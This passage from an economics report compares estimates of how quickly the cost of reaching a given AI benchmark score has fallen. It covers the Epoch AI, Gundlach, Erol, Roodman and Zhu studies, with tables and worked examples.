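The 400x figure doesn't match Epoch's main table, which gives about 250x for the same threshold. Epoch doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the check used Epoch's own test results, while the main table also includes scores from Artificial Analysis, and small differences in scores can change which models qualify.

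Phi 4 scored 53 percent in Epoch's table, below the 56 percent threshold, but 56.1 percent in its developers' tests. If it had qualified, the series would have ended in December 2024 with Phi 4 at $0.12, after only three prices, and the rate would have been about 2,900x per year.

### The cost of running a benchmark

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured evaluation cost directly and included reasoning models. They took the token counts from Epoch's benchmark runs and multiplied them by the lowest prices on archived pages from Artificial Analysis, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

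ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where scores have little room to move. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. The main estimates exclude any model that had a lower score and a higher cost than an earlier model.

The next table shows the results for GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. AIME here is a set of practice problems for a difficult American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for models to fix.

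| Benchmark | Fall per year | 90% interval | Open models only | Open models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | too few models | too few models |

A value below 1x means the cost rose, so the software result is compatible with no progress. The estimate that better algorithms lower costs by about 3x per year comes from the last column. Gundlach and colleagues used the decline for open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30 percent a year. The remaining decline reflects every other technical improvement, including better training data and more efficient model designs.

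They gave three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch's. They counted tokens, they studied a later period, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason is convincing for reasoning models, which Epoch excluded.

The second reason is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues suggested that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the technology's first years, but when Epoch excluded prices from before 2024, its median rate of decline rose. A later period would lower the estimate only if the decline slowed again in 2025. More data makes extreme results from a handful of prices less likely, but doesn't by itself lower the rate.

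The rate depends on the score level here too. For the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, they found a rate of 31x per year, which is not far below 42x, the slowest of Epoch's four trends on that benchmark.

These declines are compatible with the 3x to 18x annual rise in the cost of running the best models. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, so about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. Epoch AI argued in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the burden of these higher costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls rapidly.

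### The cost of a correct answer

Evaluation cost includes the money that a model spends on wrong answers, but it doesn't show what a correct one costs. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured this with a simple ratio:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability of a correct answer

A model that costs two cents per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of four cents. For each problem, Erol and colleagues took the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models, or the estimated cost of hiring a human expert if that was lower. They then averaged these costs over all the problems in a benchmark.

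Erol and colleagues fitted a curve to this cost that levels off at a minimum. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the cost above that minimum halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. A halving time of h months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so these parts fell by 24.5x and 3.23x per year, the rates that Gundlach and colleagues quote from this study. If the minimum is above zero, the total cost fell more slowly.

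Because the study includes a human expert, its rates also reflect gains in ability as well as lower prices for the same ability. On AIME 2024, the average cost per problem was $14.01 if a customer could choose only between GPT-4o and an expert, and $2.03 if o3-mini, a small reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o. Most of that saving probably came from problems that o3-mini could solve and GPT-4o could not, which spared the customer the expert's fee.

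On at least one set of coding tasks, the cost per task fell at a rate close to Epoch's median. The cost of reaching a given score on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or fell about 64x per year. Other ways of fitting the trend give rates from 33x to 146x. These costs use 2025 prices even for older models, which matters mainly for open models.

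### Epoch's 2026 estimate

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which Epoch published in September 2026, measured the cost per question on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13x per year. According to Zhu, the method uses the lowest cost of reaching each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. It therefore includes the reasoning models that Epoch's 2025 study left out.

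The rate again depends on the task. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) give rates of 7x to 10x per year for games and 16x to 19x for mathematics. This range is much narrower than Epoch's earlier 9x to 900x. They describe the figures as reasonably representative but not exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

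Their main example shows a much steeper decline than the average. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The cost had fallen 725-fold, or about 80x per year.

The report finds that the cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, which is its most useful result for interpreting the 2025 study. When models first reach that level, the cost falls by 66 percent per quarter, or a factor of 75 per year. Two years later, it falls by 32 percent per quarter, or a factor of 4.7 per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

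This makes it risky to extend a short early trend to a full year. Suppose the annual rate of decline slows from 75x to 4.7x over two years, with its logarithm falling in a straight line. The cost then falls by a factor of about 37 in the first year and about 9 in the second. Someone who measured only the first seven months and extended that pace to a year would estimate a factor of about 50 for the first year, which is a third too high.

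A slowdown of this size explains only a small part of the fastest results from 2024. Epoch's three trends for GPT-4o's level on science and mathematics questions also cover seven months, but their rates are 700x to 880x per year, about ten times the average starting rate in the 2026 report. Most of the difference must come from other causes, such as Phi 4's low price and the small number of models in each trend.

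Age also helps explain why price declines seemed to speed up in 2024 at some performance levels and slow down at others. GPT-3's score on MMLU was more than two years old in January 2024, and the price of matching it fell by only 3x to 4x per year after that, close to the 4.7x in the new report. But age can't explain why prices fell faster at GPT-4 Turbo's level after its first two months. Something else must have lowered prices in 2024, and competition is a plausible cause.

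### Why an average over the market falls more slowly

Zhu's index, which fell by about 40 percent a year, covers the whole market. It estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then fits the equation

ln(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how prices change at constant capability. The index falls by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 1.7x. All of this fall came from the rising capability of the models on sale, which was worth 0.58 a year at prevailing prices. Zhu's first version gave a faster fall of 0.73 a year because a change in the source of the prices distorted its last month.

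The next table compares the main estimates.

| Study | What it prices | What it holds fixed | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from the cheapest model | A minimum benchmark score | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | The score, through a regression | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 5x to 10x |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer | The set of problems | May 2024 to Feb 2025 | 3.2x and 24.5x |
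| Roodman | A benchmark question | A benchmark score | 2023 to 2026 | 13x |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market | Estimated capability | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 1.7x |

An average can fall much more slowly than the lowest price. Suppose three equally capable models cost $10, $8 and $6 per million tokens. A year later they are still on sale at the same prices, and a fourth, equally capable model costs $0.50. The lowest price has fallen by a factor of 12, but the average has fallen only by a factor of two, from $7.83 to $3.94. These averages are geometric means, which suit an index built on logarithms.

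The lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell slowly, so averaging isn't the whole explanation. The lowest price fell by about 1.6x per year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 2.3x per year among those above the 75th percentile.

The choice of period may explain some of the remaining gap. Zhu's index fell only in 2025 and showed no clear movement from January to July 2026. Roodman's cost per question also includes any savings from models that answer the same question with fewer tokens, which prices per token leave out.

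Zhu gave every model listing similar weight, regardless of how many customers used it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related index fell by about 7x per year without weights and about 22x per year when Zhu weighted the models by how many tokens customers used. This suggests that an unweighted average can understate how much customers save by switching models. But the 56 models come from a single marketplace, so the result may not hold for the whole market.

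The index also depends heavily on which benchmarks measure capability. Zhu found signs of possible contamination, where models have trained on the test questions, in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it lowered the yearly fall by 0.40 or 0.51, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates. Under the study's main method, the reduction was only 0.17, and the uncertainty range included zero.

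The ranking can stay the same while the index changes because the index depends on the distances between models. Removing the six benchmarks left the average gain in capability about the same, but it roughly halved the estimated price of each unit of capability under the two methods with large reductions. Epoch's concern about overfitting therefore applies to broad indexes as well as to single benchmarks.

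Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year in logarithms, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the index can't reflect changes in how many tokens a model used. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's 2026 data, too few to test the 13x estimate.
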